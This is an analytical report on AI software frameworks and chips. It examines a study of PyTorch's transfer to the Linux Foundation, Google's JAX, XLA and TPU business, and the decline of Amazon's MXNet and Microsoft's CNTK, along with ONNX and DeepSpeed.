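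Over PyTorch's whole history up to 2024, Meta employees made 71% of the commits, employees of other companies made 18%, and everyone else made 11%. Meta's share is lower than in Osborne and colleagues' table partly because Yue and Nagle counted more repositories and included contributors without a company in the total.

For each person and month, they recorded whether the person made any commits, and how many. They divided the 42 months into three periods. The first runs to March 2022. The second, which they call the transition, runs from April to September 2022, when Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed in principle on the transfer and were privately recruiting a few companies. The third is the year after the announcement.

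Comparing activity before and after would credit the transfer with everything else that happened in 2022. Yue and Nagle used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. Their equation is

$$Y_{it} = \beta_{\text{post}}(\text{Treat}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_{\text{trans}}(\text{Treat}_i \times \text{Trans}_t) + \alpha X_{it} + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

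Here $Y_{it}$ is the activity of person $i$ in month $t$. The term $\gamma_i$ accounts for some people always being more active than others, $\delta_t$ for some months being busier for everyone, and $X_{it}$ for any other characteristics included. The unexplained remainder is $\varepsilon_{it}$. $\text{Treat}_i$ is 1 for members of the group of interest, such as employees of chip makers, and 0 for the comparison group. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 in the year after the announcement, and $\text{Trans}_t$ is 1 in the transition. The important number is $\beta_{\text{post}}$, the extra change in the group of interest, relative to the comparison group, between the first period and the last.

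For example, the share of chip makers' contributors who were active in an average month rose from 9.93% to 20.15%. Among other outside companies it fell from 11.95% to 10.66%. So

$$\beta_{\text{post}} = (20.15 - 9.93) - (10.66 - 11.95) = 11.51 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Everyone who worked on PyTorch experienced the transfer, so no perfect comparison group exists. Yue and Nagle tried three: contributors without a company affiliation, employees of outside companies that don't make chips, and outside companies' contributors to TensorFlow, which stayed with Google.

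### Chip makers did more and users did not

The estimates imply the following shares of each group's contributors who made at least one commit in an average month.

| Group | Before | Transition | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
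| No company affiliation | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle put the rise among all outside companies at about 25%, dividing the increase by the later level. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives 35%. But outside companies gained only 3.1 percentage points relative to people without a company, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true gain could easily be zero.

The result for chip makers is much firmer. They gained 9.4 points relative to people without a company and 11.5 relative to other outside companies, and both estimates are several times their standard errors. By the usual calculation, chip makers' activity doubled, from about 26 active people a month to about 53, though Yue and Nagle describe the increase as 47%. Meta had more than 170 active people a month.

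The comparison with TensorFlow suggests that chip makers' growing interest in AI software does not explain the effect on PyTorch. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Meta's announcement, which may have prompted chip makers to do more for AI software, but they should then have increased their work on TensorFlow too. Their activity there fell by 3.5 points, while that of other outside companies fell by 5.3. After subtracting this small relative gain, Yue and Nagle still find an effect of 9.8 points on PyTorch.

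Google, Intel and Apple had the clearest increases in contributions. Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell, although it had made more commits than any other outside company. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia already had a good deal of influence over PyTorch and that its GPUs were so popular that they were unlikely to lose support. AMD's GPUs, by contrast, had no official PyTorch package until March 2021. Nvidia may also have found it easier to influence a project with one owner than one with a board full of competitors. This explanation is sensible, but Yue and Nagle offered it after seeing the data. If hold-up theory can explain both an increase and a decrease in this way, Nvidia's case does little to support it.

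### Meta's own contributions

Meta's participation fell sharply from its peak during the transition, but only to about its average for the first two years. Because Meta's activity had been growing, the measured decline depends on when the data start. Relative to people without a company affiliation, the decline is 0.5 points and not statistically significant if the data start in April 2020, but 1.4 points and significant if they start a year later. Nagle (2024) reported a "significant decrease" in Meta's contributions in the abstract of the September 2024 version. In the April 2025 version, this became a "small decrease", which fits the estimates better.

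Many experienced Meta contributors made their last commit shortly before the announcement. They may have left because Meta no longer expected to control the project, or because it had other priorities. Meta also laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. Yue and Nagle don't claim that the transfer caused the decline in Meta's contributions, because Meta chose when to make the transfer. Meta's incentives also depended on its own use of PyTorch. It said in 2022 that PyTorch would remain its primary framework for both research and products, so it needed the software to work well whoever sat on the board.

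Yue and Nagle conclude that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving little or no net increase in activity. Their averages imply about 311 active people a month before the transition, 399 during it and 354 in the year after. The rise from before to after is about 14%, and contributors with no company affiliation make up some two-fifths of it. Commits did not necessarily rise by as much, because Meta's employees make far more of them per person. "No net increase" is too strong for the number of people taking part, but Yue and Nagle are right that the change was modest compared with the publicity around the transfer.

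### Did the transfer cause the increase?

The timing doesn't fit the hold-up explanation well, because most of the chip makers' increase came during the transition, before the public knew about the transfer. Yue and Nagle reply that some companies knew early, but they have no record of which ones. The most likely are the companies that joined the first board, which included AMD, Google and Nvidia. Yet Yue and Nagle estimate that activity during the transition rose more at chip makers outside that board (9.7 points) than at those on it (7.3 points). At least one project clearly began earlier. PyTorch announced support for the GPUs in Apple's Macs in May 2022, so Apple must have been working on it for some time before then.

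The gap widened in the following year, to 14.7 points for chip makers outside the first board and 5.5 for those on it. Yue and Nagle write that activity fell among chip makers on the board, but their coefficients add up to an increase. They infer that having a seat on the board didn't matter, since a chip maker without a vote could still feel safer once Meta had to share power with others. That is possible, but it is less convincing because the chip makers on the board, which had the best information and gained the most power, responded less.

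Meta had also given up less control by then than Yue and Nagle imply. Meta still held a majority of the board's votes during their final period, which runs from October 2022 to September 2023. Technical decisions stayed with the maintainers, as PyTorch (2022) had announced, and Yue and Nagle note in a footnote that only Meta employees could complete a merge as late as July 2024. If chip makers were reacting to the transfer, they were reacting to the prospect of shared control. That would be reasonable for a company planning a backend that must last many years. Linux Foundation staff also told Yue and Nagle that companies had raised the issue of support for various chips with the board.

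Google's commits raise another difficulty, because almost all of them went to PyTorch/XLA, a separate repository for running PyTorch on TPUs. (Google has since started a new project, TorchTPU, for the same purpose.) This TPU work justifies counting Google as a chip maker here. But the Linux Foundation took technical control only of PyTorch's main repository, so Google's extra work went mostly into code that change didn't cover. When Yue and Nagle use the main repository alone, the effect in the comparison with TensorFlow shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.3, which is only borderline significant, and the effect on the number of commits is no longer distinguishable from zero. These results are clearly weaker than the main ones, although Yue and Nagle call them equivalent.

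TensorFlow also can't serve as a control for changes that made only PyTorch more attractive. PyTorch was already becoming more popular with researchers, and in December 2022 its developers announced version 2.0, whose new compiler gave chip makers more to adapt to their hardware. A company could have moved its budget from TensorFlow to PyTorch for either reason. Yue and Nagle point out that very few individuals switched between the two, but a company can shift its spending by hiring new people.

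Uncertainty about who worked for whom is less of a problem. About 31% of the email addresses used by chip makers' employees didn't identify an employer, compared with 15% at Meta. Yue and Nagle also counted anyone who had ever worked at Meta as a Meta contributor. When they relied on email addresses alone, the effect was still 7.9 points. They counted Quansight as an independent user despite its contract with Meta. Its 22 contributors are too few to explain the result for participation. But they made 3,703 commits, more than Microsoft and Amazon combined, so they could distort comparisons of commit counts.

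Yue and Nagle also checked whether chip makers were only taking over work that Meta had dropped. They divided the code into 158 parts and found that chip makers tended to do less where Meta did less, which makes this explanation unlikely.

One of the researchers, Nagle, has close ties to the Linux Foundation. His CV lists four grants from the foundation, shared with a colleague and worth about \$1.66 million between 2018 and 2024 (Nagle, 2025). In May 2025, a month after the date on the draft, the foundation appointed him its Advising Chief Economist (Linux Foundation, 2025). The draft discloses the funding and states that the foundation had no role in the analysis, although its employees supplied the information used to date the transition. There is little sign that these ties made the findings more flattering. Yue and Nagle report a disappointing effect on overall activity and warn against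 promoting shared governance "at all costs". The paper was still under review in September 2025, and no later version seems to have appeared.

The records cover only one project, one transfer and a handful of large chip makers, so more statistical tests on the same months can't show whether hold-up was the main obstacle to investment. Meta's loss of its extra board votes in September 2025 offers a better test. If hold-up was the main obstacle, companies still wary of those votes should have begun to invest more as that date approached, including in the main repository.

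## Google's TensorFlow, JAX and TPU chips

Google runs TensorFlow and JAX itself, whereas Meta transferred PyTorch to a foundation. Google also leads the development of the XLA compiler, designs the TPU and rents it out through Google Cloud. A developer who trains a JAX model on a rented TPU therefore depends on Google at every level from the framework to the data centre. Amazon has chips and a cloud but no popular framework of its own.

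### TensorFlow's rise and decline

Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. Its engineers had been using DistBelief, an in-house system that was hard to configure and so closely tied to Google's own machines that they could hardly share research code with outsiders. Google said it hoped a common tool would speed up machine-learning research, and it probably also wanted to recruit people who already knew its software. Selling TPUs was probably not an immediate aim, since Google had not yet announced the chips and customers could not rent one until 2018.

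TensorFlow was good for building products because developers could save the graph of a calculation and run it on a server, and later on a phone or in a web browser. But the graph slowed down researchers, who had to create "placeholders" for the data, open a "session" to run the calculation and trace any errors through unfamiliar C++ code.

In 2019 Google responded with TensorFlow 2, which used eager execution by default and made Keras, a simpler interface, the usual way to define a model. By then researchers had been publishing PyTorch code for more than two years. Many older TensorFlow programs needed changes to run on the new version, so a team that had to rewrite its code could just as well move to PyTorch.

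Users had little reason to stay with TensorFlow for its speed. In a 2022 comparison that Ba Alawi cites, training a network took about 17 hours with PyTorch and 22 with TensorFlow. One test can't show which framework is faster in general, but TensorFlow's computation graph was supposed to make it faster. Google's own researchers were also leaving TensorFlow, and its lab DeepMind announced in 2020 that it was using JAX.

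In 2026 TensorFlow is used mainly by companies that built products on it years ago. Researchers who want to start from a published model have less and less reason to use it. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* shows that version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supports neither TensorFlow nor Flax, was still current on October 29, 2026. For JAX users, Hugging Face is working to make its models compatible with MaxText, Google's JAX software for training language models.

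Google has also shifted its attention away from TensorFlow. In 2024 it renamed TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones, "LiteRT", partly because the software now also runs models from PyTorch and JAX. Google recommends JAX for training large models on TPUs.

### How JAX turns a Python function into a TPU program

Google researchers released JAX in 2018. Its developers still describe it as "a research project, not an official Google product", although Google uses it to train its Gemini models.

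JAX can run operations one at a time, as PyTorch does, but it gets most of its speed from compiling whole functions. Take a function called SELU, which many neural networks have applied to every number a layer produces:

$$\text{selu}(x) = 1.05 \times \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1.67\,(e^{x} - 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The developer writes a function in ordinary Python and wraps it in `jax.jit`. The first time the program calls the function, JAX runs the Python code with stand-ins called tracers instead of the real data. A tracer for a list of five numbers holds only the list's length and the type of number. The tracers record every operation that the function applies to them.

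JAX turns this record into a short program in its own intermediate language, called a jaxpr. For SELU, the jaxpr in JAX's *Key concepts* contains six operations, which look like this without the notes on types:

```
b = gt a 0.0          (is the input above zero?)
c = exp a
d = mul 1.67 c
e = sub d 1.67
f = select_n b e a    (take a where b is true, otherwise e)
g = mul 1.05 f
```

JAX next translates the jaxpr into StableHLO, a standard set of operations that compilers for different chips can read, and passes it to XLA. Because XLA receives all six operations together, it can merge them into one kernel, so the chip reads each number from memory once and writes a result back once.

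Finally, XLA generates instructions for the chip. Most of a TPU's arithmetic takes place in a square grid of multiplying units, which Google enlarged from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256 in its Trillium generation, according to *TPUv7*, a report by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Numbers flow from one unit to the next, so the compiler has to plan which data arrive where. It can do so because the tracers have already recorded the size of every table. JAX saves the compiled program and reuses it whenever the function receives inputs of the same size and type, skipping the Python code.

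JAX's *Just-in-time compilation* reports that running SELU on a million numbers took 5.67 milliseconds when JAX sent the operations one at a time and 0.66 milliseconds after compilation, almost nine times faster. SELU is a favourable example, though, because it does very little arithmetic on each number it reads. A large matrix multiplication spends much more of its time on arithmetic, so merging operations saves a smaller share of the total.

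The same approach helps with models too large for one chip. The developer specifies how to divide the tables among the chips, and the compiler works out what each chip should calculate and when the chips must exchange results. Iyer and Kilaru (2025) write in *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* that Google's Pathways software then coordinates tens of thousands of chips while researchers write code as if for a single machine. They report that the South Korean company Kakao increased the throughput of its language models 2.7 times with Google's JAX tools. Iyer and Kilaru both work for Google, and they don't separate how much of the gain came from JAX and how much from the chips.

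### What JAX demands of the programmer

A function compiled with JAX should depend only on its inputs and do nothing except return a result. In PyTorch, a developer can add a line that prints the loss at every training step. In a compiled JAX function, an ordinary Python `print` runs only during tracing, so the developer sees a description of a tracer once and then nothing. JAX has a separate command for printing at every step. Adding each result to a list outside the function fails in a similar way, often without an error message.

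Decisions that depend on the data also need special treatment. The line `if x > 0:` causes an error in a compiled function because the tracer has no value to compare with zero. The developer can use a command such as `jax.lax.cond`, much as users of early TensorFlow needed special instructions for loops. The developer can also mark `x` as a fixed value, but JAX must then recompile the function for every new value of `x`.

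Unnecessary compilation can cancel out the gain in speed. In one example from the documentation, a short loop takes 3 milliseconds if JAX reuses the compiled function. If the developer redefines the function inside the loop, JAX compiles it again on every pass and the loop takes about 450 milliseconds.

These demands are easier to accept for a lab that trains one large model for weeks, because it compiles a training step once and repeats it many thousands of times. A student who changes the model every ten minutes has to keep waiting for it to recompile. The student can turn compilation off while looking for a mistake, which early TensorFlow didn't allow, but the code still has to follow JAX's rules to run fast.

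### Who decides what goes into JAX and XLA

JAX and XLA use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. It also grants a licence to contributors' patents that cover their contributions. AMD, for instance, maintains its own public fork of JAX.

Outsiders have much less say over the official versions. According to JAX's *About the project*, the core team decides which changes to accept, and it defends this simple arrangement as a way to keep pace with research. Nvidia's engineers contribute frequently, but JAX has no board on which Nvidia could vote. Contributors must sign Google's contributor agreement, which lets them keep the copyright but allows Google to use and redistribute their work. Under JAX's contribution rules, a maintainer also starts a final set of tests on GPUs and TPUs, and the detailed results aren't public.

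The rules for XLA matter more to Google's competitors, because several of them use the compiler for their own chips. Google develops XLA with other companies through the OpenXLA project, whose partners include Alibaba, Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, Meta and Nvidia. In a statement published by OpenXLA, an Amazon vice president says that Amazon's software for its Trainium chips relies on XLA. When OpenXLA was introduced to the public in March 2023, AMD said that it valued "projects with open governance", according to BigDATAwire's *OpenXLA delivers flexibility for ML apps* (2023).

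OpenXLA drafted rules that would have fitted that description. As at PyTorch, maintainers would have been appointed as individuals, on merit, and companies could not have bought seats. Three-quarters of the core maintainers could have removed the project's leader. OpenXLA later marked the draft "effectively deprecated" and promised a more streamlined version. No replacement seems to have appeared, and by April 2026 OpenXLA had archived its repository for community documents.

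Google's leadership of StableHLO was also supposed to be temporary. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO Governance*, Google's engineers took charge for a "bootstrapping phase" in 2022, and finding a way for outsiders to become technical leaders was a high priority. Two years later, OpenXLA's contribution rules still required Google's maintainers to approve every new operation.

Google also controls the merging of changes to XLA. An outside engineer proposes a change on GitHub, and once a reviewer approves it, Google copies it into an internal system and tests it with private code from Google and other chip makers. If a test fails, a Google employee explains what the engineer needs to fix. Under OpenXLA's current rules, nine engineers at partner companies are "co-maintainers", who check their own companies' proposals first. Google aims to review and merge half of the proposals they approve within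 three business days and 80% within five, and promises to document why it refuses any. Co-maintainers can therefore get a faster answer from Google, but they can't merge changes themselves, whereas PyTorch's outside maintainers now can.

Chip makers can avoid some of this process. An interface called PJRT lets a company connect its chip to JAX with a separate plug-in. JAX's developers say a team at Apple has been working on one for Apple's GPUs. This reduces the risk of hold-up, because Google can't reject code that Apple keeps in its own repository, but a change to the interface could still break the plug-in.

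The open licence also does not cover some of the software for Google's own chip. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Google had not published the part of XLA that compiles programs for TPUs, the software that runs the compiled programs, or its MegaScale code for training across several large groups of TPUs. The part of XLA that compiles for Nvidia GPUs was public. TPU users struggled to find out why their programs failed.

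| Part | What outsiders may do | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|
| JAX | Use, change and sell it | The JAX core team |
| XLA's public code | Use, change and sell it | Google, sometimes after a partner's review |
| StableHLO | Use, change and sell it | Google's maintainers, as of 2024 |
| A plug-in for another chip | Write one and keep it private | The company that writes it |
| XLA's TPU code | Run it, but not read it, as of November 2025 | Google |
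| TPUs | Rent them or, more recently, buy them | Google |

### From Google's own data centres to Oracle's

Google Cloud began renting out TPUs in 2018, but Google kept most of them for itself for several years. In 2022 the cloud business won control of the group that sells TPUs and received far more of the chips for its customers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025). Google began offering TPUs for customers' own data centres in 2025. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in July 2026 that the first ones had arrived in the second quarter of that year (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026).

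Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for TPUs. In October 2025 it said it would use up to a million of them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would sell Anthropic 400,000 for about \$10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about \$42 billion.

A year later, the sums in Anthropic's stock-market filing were much larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists \$161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, \$114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud, and \$125 billion to \$150 billion that Anthropic might spend on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. He puts the total at roughly \$400 billion. But it is unclear from the filing how much of the Google Cloud money is for TPUs, and the last amount is an estimate. Only the \$161.2 billion in leases is both committed and clearly for TPUs.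 Google has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so some of this demand comes from a company that Google helps to fund.

Google also uses its credit to secure data-centre space for its TPUs. A data-centre lease typically runs for 15 years or more, while AI chips are worth using for only four or five. Landlords therefore hesitate to sign with a young cloud company such as Fluidstack, which operates TPUs for Anthropic. Google promises to cover the rent if Fluidstack can't pay. By July 2026 it had agreed to cover up to \$44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from \$6.5 billion in September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026).

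Other large customers followed. Tom's Hardware reports that TPUs now run in Meta's data centres. In October 2026 Oracle announced that it would offer Google's newest TPUs from 2027, the first major rival cloud to do so. The same week, The Information reported that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs. Parekh notes that OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead work on making its most advanced models run well on them.

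According to Chen's *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (2026), Google has also approached smaller cloud companies that Nvidia backs. These companies may be harder to persuade. Patel and colleagues argue that such companies have a strong reason to avoid competing chips, because they want Nvidia to keep supplying them with its latest GPUs.

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to \$30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but gave no figure. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, stressed that customers were buying hardware, system software and compilers together (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*).

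Google still decides who gets its TPUs. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July that the first priority was to allocate what Google needed for its own most advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google in that field. JAX's open licence lets them fork the software if they dislike the direction Google takes, but it doesn't give them access to TPUs in a shortage.

### Did JAX attract customers to TPUs or keep them away?

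The best evidence that JAX kept customers away from TPUs is a December 2025 Reuters report. Business customers had been telling Google that TPUs were harder to adopt because using them traditionally meant switching from PyTorch to JAX. Google's engineers had spent years tuning the chips for JAX, which they used themselves, while Nvidia's engineers had been tuning PyTorch for GPUs. A company with PyTorch code therefore had to do significant extra work before a TPU would perform as well as an Nvidia chip.

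Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and Google's spokesperson didn't discuss the details. But Google's spending supports the sources' account. The company was putting far more people and money than before into TorchTPU, a project to make PyTorch run well on its chips, which would make little sense if customers were happy to switch to JAX.

Several teams in Meta's research lab used TPUs between 2020 and 2023 through PyTorch/XLA, Google's earlier software for running PyTorch on TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that it never spread widely inside Meta, and that Meta's leaders cancelled the contracts in 2023. When Meta became interested in TPUs again, it still didn't want to move to JAX.

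The argument that JAX attracts customers rests on a few very capable companies. Iyer and Kilaru name Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that use it to build large models. Apple used TPUs and JAX-based software to train the language models it introduced in 2024. However, xAI has used JAX mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, so a company that chooses JAX doesn't necessarily choose Google's chips. Anthropic had employees who already knew TPUs from working at Google, and it had the resources to write its own kernels.

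Price probably mattered more to these labs than the framework. Patel and colleagues estimate that a 2025-generation TPU could cost outside customers up to 30% less per hour than a comparable Nvidia system, including all running costs. If moving a company's code to JAX and tuning it costs \$3 million, and the two chips do the same amount of work per hour, then at a 30% saving the company must spend more than \$10 million on computing before the move pays off. Anthropic easily passes that threshold, but a start-up with a \$2 million computing budget would lose money.

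JAX therefore seems to have kept many ordinary PyTorch users away from TPUs, but not the few labs that account for most of the announced spending. It may have made TPUs more attractive to people who had learned it at Google, but none of the known deals shows that a customer chose the chips because of the framework. OpenAI standardised on PyTorch in 2020 and still plans to buy TPUs.

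## Amazon and Microsoft after their own frameworks failed

Amazon and Microsoft each tried to establish their own framework. Amazon backed MXNet, and Microsoft built CNTK, later renamed the Cognitive Toolkit. Both projects have ended, but the companies evidently did not need to own a popular framework to run the world's two largest cloud businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, or to secure promises of hundreds of billions of dollars from leading AI labs.

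### Amazon's bet on MXNet

MXNet came out of several universities, including the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon. In November 2016, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, named it the company's "deep learning framework of choice" on his blog. The post, All Things Distributed's *MXNet* (2016), emphasises how well MXNet used many GPUs at once. When Amazon trained an image-recognition model on increasing numbers of GPUs, it got 85% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, a rate at which 16 GPUs would do the work of 13 or 14.

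Vogels also promised that AWS would support every popular framework. AWS already offered a machine image (a ready-made copy of a computer's software) with MXNet, TensorFlow, CNTK and three other frameworks installed alongside Nvidia's drivers. Customers paid for the machine whichever framework they used, so this revenue didn't depend on MXNet's success.

In January 2017, MXNet entered the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects and gives authority over them to individuals, not companies. Wood wrote in *Excited about MXNet joining Apache!*, a post on AWS's news blog, that Amazon's team had proposed the move.

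Amazon's employees remained prominent. The Apache Software Foundation's *MXNet*, a collection of board minutes, records that more than 100 people attended the first Seattle meetup, in April 2018, only 15% of them from outside Amazon. Seattle is Amazon's home city, and most contributors in the Korean group worked elsewhere. The same month, the project reported that it was trying to limit private discussions to "only a few individuals" before moving them to the public mailing list, where everyone else would have "a fair chance" to influence the outcome. One of Apache's mentors replied that this fell below the foundation's minimum standard and called the phrase "insulting".

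### How MXNet ran out of engineers

The minutes also show how many people were still writing code.

| Period | People who made commits | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 68 | 217 |
| October to November 2021 (one month) | 17 | 49 |
| Quarter reported in autumn 2022 | 15 | 193 |
| Quarter reported in March 2023 | 5 | 30 |

The first two rows cover a month each and the last two cover a quarter each, so the later decline was steeper than it looks. The project also reported MXNet's total number of contributors, but this hid the decline because it included anyone who had ever made a change. The total rose from 523 in April 2018 to 875 in June 2023, by which time development had almost stopped.

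Amazon had begun moving its own products by then. Sockeye, the toolkit behind Amazon's translation service, originally ran on MXNet. In *Sockeye 3* (July 2022), Hieber, Denkowski and colleagues presented a version rebuilt on PyTorch, which they said gave researchers "a familiar starting point". They compared its speed with other PyTorch toolkits but not with the old MXNet version, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than any speed advantage.

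Two months later, Apache promoted MXNet from its incubator to a full project. MXNet gained a management committee of about 50 people but no paid engineers. In March 2023 the project told Apache's board that "the main contributing groups gradually disengaged". It didn't name the groups, but Amazon is the obvious candidate.

The project's chair, Sheng Zha, set out the remaining choices that June in *[RFC] Future of Apache MXNet* (2023): find enough people to maintain the code, give MXNet a new purpose or retire it. Twenty-one committee members had answered a roll call, but not enough of them were ready to do the work. One user replied that MXNet could run models too large for PyTorch or TensorFlow on the same GPUs. The user wanted to contribute more but admitted they lacked the skills.

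On September 20, 2023, Apache's board voted unanimously to end the project because it was inactive. Zha's reports date its founding as a full project to exactly one year earlier. The code went to the "Attic", where Apache keeps retired projects, and the move was completed in February 2024, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache MXNet*.

Apache kept MXNet's name and code available, but it could not sustain development without companies willing to pay engineers. Amazon's withdrawal may have been as much a result of MXNet's decline as a cause of it, since users were already leaving for PyTorch. Even so, PyTorch faces a similar risk because its foundation also relies on companies for engineers and testing machines. The risk is much smaller for PyTorch because several large companies need it.

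Users could keep their MXNet programs, but support for the related software gradually declined. Nvidia's library for loading training data supported MXNet only up to version 1.39, according to Nvidia's *MXNet*. In AWS's *Neuron support for MxNet enters maintenance mode*, Amazon limited support for MXNet on its own AI chips to critical security fixes and advised customers to migrate to PyTorch or TensorFlow. AWS's *Resources for using Apache MXNet with Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends the same two frameworks for new projects. AWS's *Prebuilt SageMaker image support policy* warns that a forecasting tool AWS built on MXNet no longer receives security patches, though customers can still run it at their own risk.

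On MXNet's forum, one team wrote in *Sad to see mxnet die* that it had used the framework successfully for years but that "the point has come to say goodbye". Another user, who had hoped Amazon would put more into MXNet, was moving to PyTorch partly because the two were so similar.

### How Microsoft stopped developing CNTK

CNTK began among Microsoft's speech researchers, who used it for speech recognition. Microsoft put it on GitHub in January 2016 and in June 2017 released Cognitive Toolkit 2.0, the first version intended for production use. That October, Microsoft and Amazon announced Gluon, a simpler programming interface that was supposed to work with both CNTK and MXNet.

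Less than two years later, Microsoft (2019) announced that version 2.7, dated March 29, 2019, would be CNTK's last main release. Microsoft might still fix bugs but would add no new features. It didn't directly explain why, but it pointed to its work on ONNX, a file format for moving trained models between frameworks, and told users they could now create ONNX files from PyTorch or TensorFlow. The most likely explanation is that too few people outside Microsoft used CNTK to justify competing with Google and Facebook.

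The end of Microsoft's CNTK was sudden for its users. In *has microsoft abandoned cntk*, a 2019 question on Stack Overflow, a developer complained that they had spent months on software that now seemed "a waste of time and money". Someone answered that CNTK was fairly complete and that Microsoft had never offered official support for it.

In July 2019, four months after the last main release of CNTK, Microsoft invested \$1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use Azure. Within a year of giving up CNTK, Microsoft had a leading AI lab as a cloud customer, and the lab had standardised on Facebook's PyTorch.

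### What an ONNX file contains and what it leaves out

Facebook and Microsoft introduced ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) in September 2017. Facebook's researchers were using PyTorch while its products ran on Caffe2. In *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, Quiñonero Candela (2017) mentions that some organisations were translating models by hand. Amazon joined them, and by December the three companies considered the format ready for production. AMD, Arm, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm had announced support by then, according to Facebook's *onnx v1 released* (2017).

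Suppose a developer has trained a small PyTorch model to estimate an apartment's monthly rent in dollars from its area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres. The two inputs form a table $X$ with one row, and the model computes

$$Y = XW + b, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 12 \\ -30 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 200.$$

For an apartment of 50 square metres, 2 kilometres from the centre, it gives $12 \times 50 - 30 \times 2 + 200 = 740$. In an ONNX file, the calculation becomes a graph with two operations:

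```
t = MatMul(X, W)
Y = Add(t, b)
```

The file also contains the values of $W$ and $b$, the type and shape of the input and output, and the version of the operation set the model uses. ONNX's specification requires a program to support every operation in that set or reject the model. The file contains no kernels, so each kind of chip still needs its own. Microsoft presented the shared format as an advantage for chip makers, which could write their optimisations once for ONNX instead of once for every framework.

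Now suppose the developer's Python code also takes 10% off any rent above \$1,000:

```
if y > 1000:
    y = 0.9 * y
```

PyTorch's original ONNX exporter ran the model once on an example and recorded the operations, much as JAX does with its tracers. If the example is the \$740 apartment, the discount doesn't apply, so the exporter writes only `MatMul` and `Add`. For an apartment of 100 square metres at the same distance, the PyTorch model gives \$1,206, but the ONNX model omits the discount and gives \$1,340. Quiñonero Candela explained this limitation in the first announcement and promised to work on it. ONNX has since gained operations for branches and loops, but the developer may have to rewrite the condition before the exporter can use them.

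Early versions of ONNX also covered only running trained models. The format can now optionally include training information, but a normal exported file leaves out the loss, the data-loading code and the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight. A company can therefore use ONNX to move a finished model to another program with fairly little work, but a research team that wants to switch frameworks still has to rewrite its training code.

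Facebook's original need for ONNX mostly disappeared when the company merged Caffe2 into PyTorch in 2018. Microsoft kept investing in the format and released ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files. It assigns parts of the model's graph to a backend for the available chip and runs anything the backend can't handle on the CPU. By 2019 Microsoft was using ONNX for models in Bing and Office, so it no longer mattered which framework its teams had trained them in.

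### DeepSpeed and Maia

ONNX Runtime mostly runs finished models. For training large ones, Microsoft released DeepSpeed in February 2020, a free add-on to PyTorch that addresses a shortage of GPU memory. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes for every weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its derivative, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. If every GPU stores all of this, a model with 7.5 billion weights needs 120 gigabytes on each one, far more than any GPU had at the time.

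DeepSpeed's ZeRO method divides the data among the GPUs, which send each other the pieces they need. With $P$ weights and $N$ GPUs, each GPU stores roughly

$$\frac{16P}{N} \text{ bytes.}$$

On 64 GPUs, the same model takes less than 2 gigabytes on each, plus memory for the intermediate results, but the GPUs spend more time communicating. DeepSpeed made it practical to train larger models in PyTorch, including on machines rented from Azure, and Microsoft didn't have to persuade anyone to learn a new framework.

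Microsoft took the same approach with its own AI chips. It announced the first, Maia 100, in November 2023 and Maia 200 in January 2026. Developers can run PyTorch models on them or write kernels in Triton. Microsoft also provides a lower-level language for engineers who need more control. It designed Maia 200 to run trained models and planned to use it for OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistant. Since Microsoft decides where those services run, it can use Maia without convincing outside developers to adopt it.

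### Amazon's chips and their customers

Amazon offers its Trainium chips only through its cloud. From the start, it needed software that let customers use code written for other companies' frameworks, so it built a development kit called Neuron. Neuron's earlier version for PyTorch relied on Google's PyTorch/XLA. With it, PyTorch collected operations into a graph instead of running them immediately. XLA put the graph into a standard form, which Amazon's own compiler turned into instructions for the chip.

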